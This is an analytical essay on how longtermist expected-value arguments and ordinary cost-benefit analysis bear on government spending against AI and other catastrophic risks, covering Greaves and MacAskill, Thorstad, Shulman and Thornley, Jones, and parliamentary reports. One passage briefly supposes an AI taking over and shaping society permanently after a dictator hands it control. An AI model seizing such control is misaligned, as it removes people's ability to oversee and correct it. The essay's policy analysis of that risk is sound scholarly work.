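With the most cautious population estimate, bednets beat both asteroid detection and pandemic preparation. Only AI work still beats bednets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports figures of this kind. Anyone who uses the cautious estimate to avoid speculation therefore has to rely on speculative probabilities instead.

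Even the asteroid estimates differ by a factor of several thousand. Greaves and colleagues also used 10¹⁴ future people, but took their other figures from Matheny's 2007 paper, in which a $20 billion deflection system halves a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. That comes to $400 per life, compared with more than $3 million for the figure in the table. Since the population is the same, the difference comes entirely from assumptions about the size of the risk and how much the money reduces it.

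### People who may never exist

The second premise rules out discounting welfare merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as close to essential. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of steady population would count for about as much as one undiscounted century, and the argument would fail. Greaves and colleagues argue against discounting by asking whether you would rather save one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now. It seems clear that you should save the two. Nearly all moral philosophers accept a zero rate, but only 38% of economists specialising in discounting did in one survey.

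Counting people who may never exist is more contentious. Bostrom restricted maxipok, his rule of thumb for avoiding existential catastrophe, to people acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". In the 2003 paper he also considered a person-affecting view, assuming that nobody alive at the time would survive to enjoy the far future. In a sudden extinction, each of the six billion people then living would lose about 40 years of life. That is a terrible loss, but he put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that preventing it would be "very important but not completely dominating".

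Greaves and MacAskill's fallback example is AI, which could affect both how many future people there are and how well they live. They describe an AI taking over, and a dictator using an AI to gain permanent power and eventually handing control to it. The AI doesn't age and can copy itself, so its goals could shape society for as long as civilisation lasts.

The reply lets many people with person-affecting views accept strong longtermism, but it supports work on AI and not asteroid defence. It fails on the strictest person-affecting views, because a different future would contain different individuals, as in Parfit's case of the woman who waits to conceive. Greaves and MacAskill think these views are too strict, because they would also undermine the case for acting on climate change. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will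 change who those people are, yet governments plainly ought to act.

### Long shots

Fanaticism, in this debate, means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine a choice. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one and leave the 1,000 people to die.

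Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2009, illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward tomorrow in return. Pascal doesn't believe him. But the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet, however small a probability Pascal gives the promise.

One defence of expected value is that the alternatives are worse. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a long series of gambles that starts with a sure thing. Each later gamble is slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but offers a much bigger prize. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble, which offers a tiny chance of a huge prize, must be better than the sure thing. Anyone who rejects that result must refuse at least one step, turning down an arbitrarily large increase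 in the prize to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in the odds.

Their other defence is more useful to a government. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. People routinely guard against smaller dangers, for example by wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive that carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Spending public money at one-in-100,000 odds therefore isn't fanatical. They concede that the worry about fanaticism has more force for a private donor giving $10,000, who at the same rate has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. The defence also doesn't cover Bostrom's famous figure of one in 100 million, which is a hundred times smaller than the driver's risk. A ministry has good reason to use the one-in-100,000 estimate instead of Bostrom's figure.

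### A dangerous future is probably a short one

Bostrom multiplies a small cut in extinction risk by all 10¹⁶ future lives. This works only if humanity, having escaped one danger, also escapes the others for a billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) points out that even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long would require keeping the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

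Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets out the simplest model of the problem, in which *v* is the value of one century of human life and *r* is a constant risk of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 0.1%, the future is worth almost a thousand centuries like the present one, but if *r* is 20%, it is worth only four. With Bostrom's population of a billion and a 20% risk, the model values reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ at about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

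This is awkward for campaigners, who usually cite a high risk of catastrophe as a reason to act. In the model, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and removing one percentage point is worth less the higher the risk is. The same effect alters practical estimates. One model of biosecurity spending put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a 20% background risk of extinction per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, far above the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need. With a 1% background risk, the original estimate barely changed.

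The multiplier returns if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying this weekend, followed by a long and happy life, with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time. If humanity faces a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 present centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a present century.

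Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting a short dangerous period followed by safety are weak. He doubts that humanity will become wise enough, or that richer societies will spend enough on protection. However, a footnote sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger by managing the other risks. This is a very large exception for AI strategy, because it means that his objection, though powerful against the 2013 calculation and ordinary biosecurity spending, doesn't settle what a safe superintelligence would be worth. People who rely on the exception still have to explain why such a system would keep every other risk close to zero for millions of years.

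Longtermists have given other replies. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argued in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a doomed civilisation with very advanced technology might still create immense welfare before it died. That may be so, but the reply also appeals to small chances of infinite value, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the more down-to-earth point that most disasters on the usual lists, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors. If so, the constant risk of extinction could be well below 20% per century, making the expected future correspondingly longer.

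### Whether anyone can aim that far

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the far future. Perhaps the most valuable thing those people could have done was to bring forward the scientific revolution, but they had no way of imagining it. They might have spread Christianity by force instead. We may be just as unable to tell what would most improve the far future.

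Greaves and MacAskill answer that expected value already allows for ignorance, and that they need only one action with a reasonable chance of helping. They calculate that AI safety work would look worse than bednets only to someone who combined the lowest estimate of future population with a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe and a belief that $1 billion would reduce that risk by only 0.001% in relative terms. They find that combination unreasonable, but they list ignorance about the far future among the weakest points in their case.

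A forum debate from May 2025, *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david*, concerned another of Thorstad's papers, in which he argues that few decisions have predictable effects on the far future. The commenter "trammell" replied that a donor can always give to asteroid monitoring, whose effects are unusually predictable. An opponent answered that hardly any longtermists do this and that they instead give to AI, where they disagree about whether accelerating "safe" research raises or lowers the risk.

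The opponent has the stronger argument on policy. Trammell's reply defends a claim about what the best available action would be, but a government needs to know whether the programme it is considering helps or harms. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues gave work at OpenAI as an example of how to make the far future better. Someone who thinks the company has mainly sped up a dangerous race can accept all their population figures and still conclude that work there makes the far future worse.

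### The phrase without the multiplier

Most of the evidence suggests that governments have not adopted the whole argument. If they had, their documents would estimate how many people might one day live, or at least say that those people count equally. Neither the American statute nor the written testimony of Matheny and Alstott counts the people who might never be born, and the Dallas Fed's chart stops at 2050.

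Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives two more cases in which worry about existential risk shaped policy: the summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill's list of "critical harms" included some that were serious but far from existential, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. A legislator could therefore support the bill without considering the far future.

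The best counterexamples come from outside AI legislation. *Our Common Agenda* counts 10.9 billion births by 2100, about a millionth of Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶. The Club of Rome's appeal to trillions of future people comes closer, but it is a commentary, not a policy. Neither multiplies its population figure by a change in risk, the step that makes the stakes astronomical in the original argument.

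Leaving out the multiplier spares officials from taking a position on possible people, fanaticism or the next billion years, but it also weakens the case for spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and only the eight billion people now alive count, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of $12,500 each. A charitable donor should then prefer bednets, which save a life for $4,000. A rich government might still fund the safety work, because it already spends far more than $12,500 to save a citizen's life. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley later based their case to governments on that fact.

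Another drawback of limiting "existential risk" to extinction, as the American statute does, is that it leaves out permanent tyranny. Greaves and MacAskill use that case to persuade people who give no moral weight to those who might never exist. The claim that extinction is especially bad depends heavily on giving them weight.

### The charge of hidden arithmetic

Some critics think longtermist arithmetic drives policy even where nobody writes it down. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes this charge. As evidence, it cites the OpenAI board's dismissal and reinstatement of Sam Altman, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's allusion to human extinction in a 2023 speech, and the alarm about existential risk surrounding the British summit. None of these events shows an official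 weighing future populations. CEPS also concludes that the people who drafted the EU's AI Act were not swayed.

CEPS's account of the theory is partly wrong. It objects that longtermists set the discount rate at zero, whereas sensible policymakers discount for inflation, opportunity cost and the chance that a benefit never arrives. But Greaves and MacAskill use a zero rate only in the sense that they don't value welfare less merely because it comes later, and they account for the chance that a benefit never arrives by multiplying by a probability. CEPS also says that longtermists attend only to the worst case. Bostrom explicitly rejected that rule, noting that no action can rule out extinction, so following it would mean we should all start partying. The complaint that survival crowds out every other goal is fairer, at least against the 2003 paper, which made reducing existential risk a utilitarian's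 "priority number one, two, three and four".

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make almost the reverse accusation, that these ideas drive the race to build AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace this cluster of movements partly to twentieth-century eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, presents their paper as an explanation of how general AI became a dominant goal. In *TESCREAL*, Torres asks who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and why, and says that powerful people in technology have embraced the movement since about 2015.

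This evidence about founders and intellectual ancestry can show that people in the companies knew the ideas, but not that the population argument settled any particular decision. The TESCREAL label makes that harder to test, because someone can want to enhance human bodies, or admire the Rationalists, without accepting any of the four premises. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the term is informative at all. Together, CEPS and the TESCREAL critics show that the size of the future doesn't determine a policy on AI. People will want to slow AI down if they see it mainly as a threat to that future, and to hurry if they see it as the way to reach the stars.

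The charge of hidden arithmetic is most plausible when applied to donors, one step before policy. The post that opened the 2025 forum debate noted that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had committed fully to AI risk partly because of longtermist arguments, and that Open Philanthropy spent heavily on projects that were arguably the best use of its money only if longtermism was true. The writer allowed that AI safety might be worth the money for people now alive. Still, Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work at CSET, RAND and Horizon. The multiplier could therefore have influenced which subjects had well-funded experts in Washington, even though the experts themselves argued from ordinary deaths and national security.

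In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who takes AI catastrophe very seriously, said he was extremely uneasy that politicians might come to see Bostrom's 2013 claim as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". He imagined an American president who learns that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, and a president who trusts the arithmetic might conclude that it is worth killing everyone in Germany. Häggström repeated the warning in 2026 in *Full speed ahead!*, about Bostrom's newer paper on timing.

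Greaves and MacAskill deny that strong longtermism justifies atrocities. They say that prohibitions on such acts are absolute or close to it, and that there is almost always a less terrible way to achieve nearly as much good. Bostrom wrote that there are clearly moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. A president who read only the sentence about the 100 million lives would not learn of these limits.

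## Cost-benefit analysis: the version built for governments

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives, and it gives almost no weight to the distant future. It puts a money value on a policy's benefits and costs, and recommends the policy if the benefits are larger. American agencies have had to analyse major regulations this way since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules because agencies didn't adequately consider the results. People can accept an argument for AI safety that passes this test without accepting claims about 10¹⁶ future lives.

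### Putting a price on a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not what they would pay to save a particular person.

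Economists estimate these sums by surveying people or observing their choices. They look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, for example, or at the extra pay workers get for the danger of servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per death prevented, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At $10 million a life, the town with the old dam should pay up to $80 million for the reinforcement that cuts expected deaths from 10 to 2.

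Agencies also discount, meaning they count a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 7% a year, $1 million in ten years is worth about $508,000 today. The usual reasons are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner. Greaves and MacAskill refused to discount welfare merely because it comes later, but agencies apply the rate to the money value of lives saved. At 7%, a life saved a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of a life saved today. An endless series of equal yearly benefits is worth only about 14 times one year's benefit, so the size of the far future hardly affects the total.

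### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, is the fullest attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophe. Both had already contributed to the longtermist literature. The paper considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It starts from Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

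- Chance of at least one catastrophe this century: 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%
- Chance per decade, if the risk is constant: about 1.85%
- An average American's chance of dying in one this decade: 1.85% × 5/9 ≈ 1%

The fraction 5/9 appears because the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. The result is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

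Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

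- American lives saved in expectation: 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500
- Value at $7 million each: about $1.27 trillion
- Value today, discounted at 7% for ten years: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package passes the cost-benefit test even on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. The analysis uses the Department of Transportation's lowest value of life and the highest official discount rate, and assumes that the government pays everything at the start and receives the benefit only at the end. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which the analysis treats as more likely, a value of $11.8 million and a 3% rate, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Those years alone are worth $517 billion under the cautious assumptions, so the package passes even if nobody else is counted.

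The weakest step is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that resemble ours in 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them. They find this plausible and call it a low bar, but admit that a full defence would need more room than a chapter allows. The estimate matters as much as the value of life and the discount rate, which come from official practice, but it rests on the writers' own judgement.

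AI is also a small part of the package, accounting for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs. Biosecurity accounts for most of the rest. The headline result therefore can't show that the AI spending is worthwhile by itself. At a value of $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage points of risk averted, $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it has about a 1-in-65,000 chance of averting a global catastrophe within the decade. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI spending implies a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 for the same money, though over a century.

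### How the answer depends on the probability

Suppose an AI safety programme would remove a tenth of whatever risk AI poses over the next ten years. The table shows the most the American government should pay for it, given the same cautious values.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Reduction, in percentage points | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | $6.5 trillion |
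| 1% | 0.1 | $646 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | $65 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | $6.5 billion |
| 0.001% | 0.0001 | $650 million |

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk this century works out at about 1% per decade. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller, or about 1 in 10,000 per decade, should still spend up to $6.5 billion. The sceptic should refuse a programme that costs $10 billion, because it breaks even only at a probability of about 1 in 6,500.

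The amounts in the last column depend on how much of the risk the programme removes as well as on the probability of the danger. If the programme removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, every amount falls by a factor of ten, just as it would if the danger were a tenth as likely. Two officials who agree about the danger can therefore disagree widely about the budget because they expect the programme to remove different shares of the risk.

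### Why a democracy can't use the longtermist argument

The astronomical-stakes argument also recommends spending on safety, but Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why governments need a second argument. Many people reject its premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. The argument also goes too far, because anyone who accepts the premise should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

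Shulman and Thornley describe what such a government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk of extinction. It could build self-sustaining underground colonies, permanently cut off from everyone else, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and sport. They use "democratically unacceptable" to mean that a democratic government could not adopt such a policy and keep it, because voters would remove that government from office.

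This argument is about voters and leaves open whether the longtermist premise is true. The chapter advises longtermists to campaign for cost-benefit analysis because it would achieve nearly everything they want. The best measures against extinction also save many lives in the near term, so an ordinary analysis would already justify funding them. Once they are funded, further spending achieves less and less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that the resulting outbreak destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

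Shulman and Thornley also warn their allies against mixing the two methods. Some longtermists count future generations when they calculate the cost per life saved, then point out that this cost is below the limit governments accept for medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley cite Matheny's 2007 paper as an example. A government that funded everything on those terms would spend far more than its citizens would tolerate.

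### What the substitute leaves out

In a cost-benefit analysis, a war that kills everyone is barely worse than Parfit's war that kills 99% of humanity. If 9 billion people are alive, killing all of them is only 1.8 times as bad as killing 5 billion, because the analysis doesn't count the history that would have followed. A permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would add nothing to Shulman and Thornley's total, though Bostrom grouped such outcomes with extinction.

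The order of priorities changes too. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 0.1%. A government that wants to save its citizens should worry a great deal about nuclear war, while a strong longtermist would probably move some of the money for preventing it to AI and pandemics.

The clearest omission is refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. They would save few of the people alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley want to include them by counting what citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments. In one precedent, the Department of Justice justified a rule on access to buildings partly by what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5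 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Longtermism therefore has a modest part in government policy, and only as far as its supporters can persuade people. They may have some success. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when people also supposed that future life would be much better than life today. Agreeing with a claim in a survey is much easier than paying a tax, though, and the $5 figure is an illustration.

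### Jones on how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones, whose 2024 model weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction, has also estimated how much to spend on AI safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) first compares AI with the pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

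That 5% is a ceiling, since it is what people should pay to remove the whole risk. To allow for the fact that money may not remove it, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The main assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
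- A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. Including one future generation as large as the current population raises the share to 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

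These percentages seem inconsistent with the model's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that 0.33-point reduction is worth about 0.6 years, so the programme costs more than twice what it saves. The March 2025 version appears to mix its units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats a ten-year sacrifice as though it lasted one year. With the units matched, the optimal spending under the baseline assumptions is zero, because even the first dollar buys at most about 60 cents' worth of safety. The 15.8% and 8.1% figures therefore shouldn't be used to set budgets, but the 5% ceiling is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the model.

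The remaining disagreement is over how much money it takes to reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the same reduction takes about a third of a year's American GDP, or some $9 trillion. Neither figure comes from measurement. The two papers cover different sets of dangers, and AI may well be harder to deal with than pandemics, but a more than twentyfold gap is easily enough to decide whether a programme passes a cost-benefit test. Studying what a billion dollars of safety research has achieved so far would probably improve these estimates more than further work on the value of life.

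### Official practice

The discount rate has changed with the administration. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on analysing regulations, and the 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a default of 2%, allowed lower rates for the very distant future, and gave more attention to future generations and catastrophic risks. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text.

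The effect on an AI policy depends on when the danger arrives. The table shows the value of Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion benefit at each rate, and also shows its value if it comes after fifty years.

| Discount rate | Benefit in 10 years | Benefit in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.04 trillion | $472 billion |
| 3% | $945 billion | $290 billion |
| 7% | $646 billion | $43 billion |

A $400 billion package passes the cost-benefit test at every discount rate considered if the benefit comes within ten years. If the benefit comes after fifty years, the package passes only at 2%. The withdrawal of the revised circular therefore matters little to someone who expects dangerous AI soon, but a great deal to someone worried about a slower threat.

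Officials based the 2% discount rate in the 2023 revision on the long-run return on government bonds, which had fallen since 2003. An economist with no interest in the far future could have made the same change, so the revision is not good evidence that longtermism had reached the budget office, and it rates as resemblance on the scale used earlier. The circular governs regulations, whereas most of Shulman and Thornley's package is spending programmes, so its rates apply more directly to a licensing rule for AI developers than to a research fund.

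Shulman and Thornley cite the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, then still a bill, as a promising step. The bill would require the president to set up an interagency committee and send Congress a detailed risk assessment with expert estimates and recommendations. RAND wrote the first assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, which published it in 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

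Such an assessment can help with the probability, but an agency that wants to regulate also has to know how much a particular rule would reduce it. If a rule on AI testing cost companies $20 billion over ten years, then on Shulman and Thornley's cautious values it would need about a 1-in-32,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe to justify its cost. Officials could argue more usefully about whether the rule had that chance than about whether AI is "an existential risk".

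### Russell's $14 quadrillion

A full analysis also has to count what safe AI would be worth, because a rule that delays it also delays its benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves, estimated this value for the Senate in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he supposes that general-purpose AI, meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant respect, could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. He estimates that this would increase world GDP roughly tenfold, with a net present value of about $14 quadrillion.

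The figure depends heavily on the discount rate, which the testimony does not give. World GDP was then about $100 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase adds about $900 trillion a year. If that gain arrived at once and lasted for ever, it would be worth about $13 quadrillion at 7%, $30 quadrillion at 3% and $45 quadrillion at 2%. The figure is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

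The condition that artificial general intelligence (AGI) be safe matters more. The summary of Russell's written testimony attributes the enormous benefits to "(safe) AGI", but he left out "safe" when he spoke, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). "If we succeed, the upside could be enormous," he said, and put the cash value at "at least $14 quadrillion". He can't have misled many people, since his next sentences were about Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control. He was also using the number to explain why companies are investing so much, not to argue for hurrying, and called it a magnet pulling them forward.

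Without the condition, a listener could still count the whole figure as a benefit. A 1% chance that the system kills everyone would reduce the expected prize by $140 trillion. It would also mean 80 million expected deaths, which would cost $800 trillion at the American value of $10 million a life. Most countries use lower values, so the true total would be smaller, but subtracting only the lost prize would leave out the larger part of the cost.

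In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, written for a forum on AI risk that December, Russell (2023) omitted the number but kept the condition, saying that the economic value of AGI would be enormous if "handled well". Two years later he gave a slightly larger number. According to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, he spoke of an estimated $15 quadrillion in potential value and again used the image of a magnet. This is weak evidence that the figure has spread, because Russell produced it himself.

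### Can anyone know the probabilities?

Many critics would reject the calculation's first input, the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and regard the reckless expansion of computing in the race for AGI as the bigger threat. On their view, Ord's 10% is an invented number, so a finance ministry that uses it would get an unreliable result however precise its arithmetic.

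Shulman and Thornley concede part of this. They call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and mention that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. They reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the risk is 1% rather than 10%, but a weaker one to someone who thinks there is no basis for any number, because claiming that the risk exceeds 1 in 6,500 also requires such a basis.

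There is better evidence for estimating the benefits of pandemic prevention than those of AI safety. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley point out that this would justify their pandemic measures without any forecast of unprecedented events. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, so the benefits of AI safety measures can't be estimated from past disasters in the same way.

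Estimates of what regulation can achieve are just as uncertain. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI methods, told the Senate Judiciary Committee at the same hearing that the right rules could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". If that probability is 1%, and a rogue AI would kill at least 5 billion people, such rules are worth about $6.4 trillion on the cautious values above. Bengio referred to his calculations but did not explain them in that answer, so senators could not tell whether the true factor was closer to 100 or to 2. A factor of 2 would halve the value of the rules to $3.2 trillion, and they would still be well worth having. The starting probability matters more, because if it is 0.001% instead of 1%, even a factor of 100 is worth only about $6.4 billion.

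### What people can afford

The value of a statistical life is based on small risks and doesn't apply to large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death should, by multiplication, pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance. Most people don't have $1 million, so they would pay only what they could, however much they wanted to live. The $6.5 trillion for a one-point reduction is already a strain, at nearly $20,000 for every American, and multiplying further soon gives sums nobody could pay.

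The limit on what people would pay to escape the danger is set by how much money they have, so an official would be wrong to conclude from it that the danger has been overpriced. The method is therefore most useful for modest programmes, where the sums involved are well within a government's means. Economists derived the $10 million from a range of choices that doesn't include halting AI development altogether, or accepting a one-in-ten chance of extinction in return for great wealth.

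Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. American agencies reduce this problem at home by using one average value for all citizens. The problem is more serious abroad, because a poor farmer in Malawi may value his life as much as anyone but be able to pay very little to protect it. Shulman and Thornley's basic calculation excludes foreigners, although an AI catastrophe would kill far more of them than Americans. They count saving foreign lives as a further reason to act, and suggest that countries share the cost. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could sensibly fund it.

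People who don't yet exist have no money, so cost-benefit analysis counts their interests only through what living people are willing to pay on their behalf, which was $5 a year in the refuges example.

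## Small, disputed and borrowed probabilities

A cost-benefit test of an AI safety programme needs an estimate of the chance of disaster, and Shulman and Thornley took theirs from Toby Ord. Public bodies have mostly avoided giving a number of their own. They describe the chance in words, consider only risks within a set period, or repeat a figure from a survey or a company executive. Any of these choices can determine where the money goes, and they are harder to check than a stated probability.

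### A remote chance

*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, ranks the dangers of AI for a government that had just hosted a summit on the worst of them. It uses the scale in Britain's National Risk Register, on which a catastrophic event kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The scale does not cover existential risk, so the report discusses it separately in seven paragraphs.

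Those paragraphs contain most of the inputs for an expected-value calculation. The committee gave severity estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion from a biological extinction event. It described the probability as a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)", and considered it almost certain that no existential disaster would happen within three years and highly likely that none would happen within ten. It did not combine the severity and probability estimates. It concluded that the government should monitor the risk without letting it distract from commercial opportunities and from smaller, more immediate dangers. The executive summary goes further and calls the concerns "exaggerated".

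Combining them would have shown how much depends on the word "remote". An event at the bottom of the catastrophic class kills 1,000 people in Britain, and human extinction would kill about 67 million. In expected British deaths, the two are equally serious if extinction is 67,000 times less likely than the smaller event. The committee's wording doesn't tell a minister whether extinction is more or less likely than that. The comparison leaves out foreigners and future generations, so it doesn't depend on a view about their moral importance that the committee might have rejected.

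British intelligence analysts use a published yardstick for such phrases, in which a remote chance is at most about 5%, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means 95% or more. If the committee used the words this way, "highly likely not within the next decade" leaves a 10% to 20% chance of an existential disaster by 2034. That is at least as high as Ord's estimate for a whole century, and too high to count as "remote". The committee probably meant a much smaller chance, but readers can't tell from the text how much smaller.

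### How a study period became a priority

The committee used a three-year horizon because it had set out to examine large language models, the technology behind chatbots, over that period. This scope affected the evidence it heard. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, said he saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell agreed that they were not on the direct path to superintelligence, because they could not make and carry out long-term plans. But he was also considering what might replace them, and he would not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix that problem.

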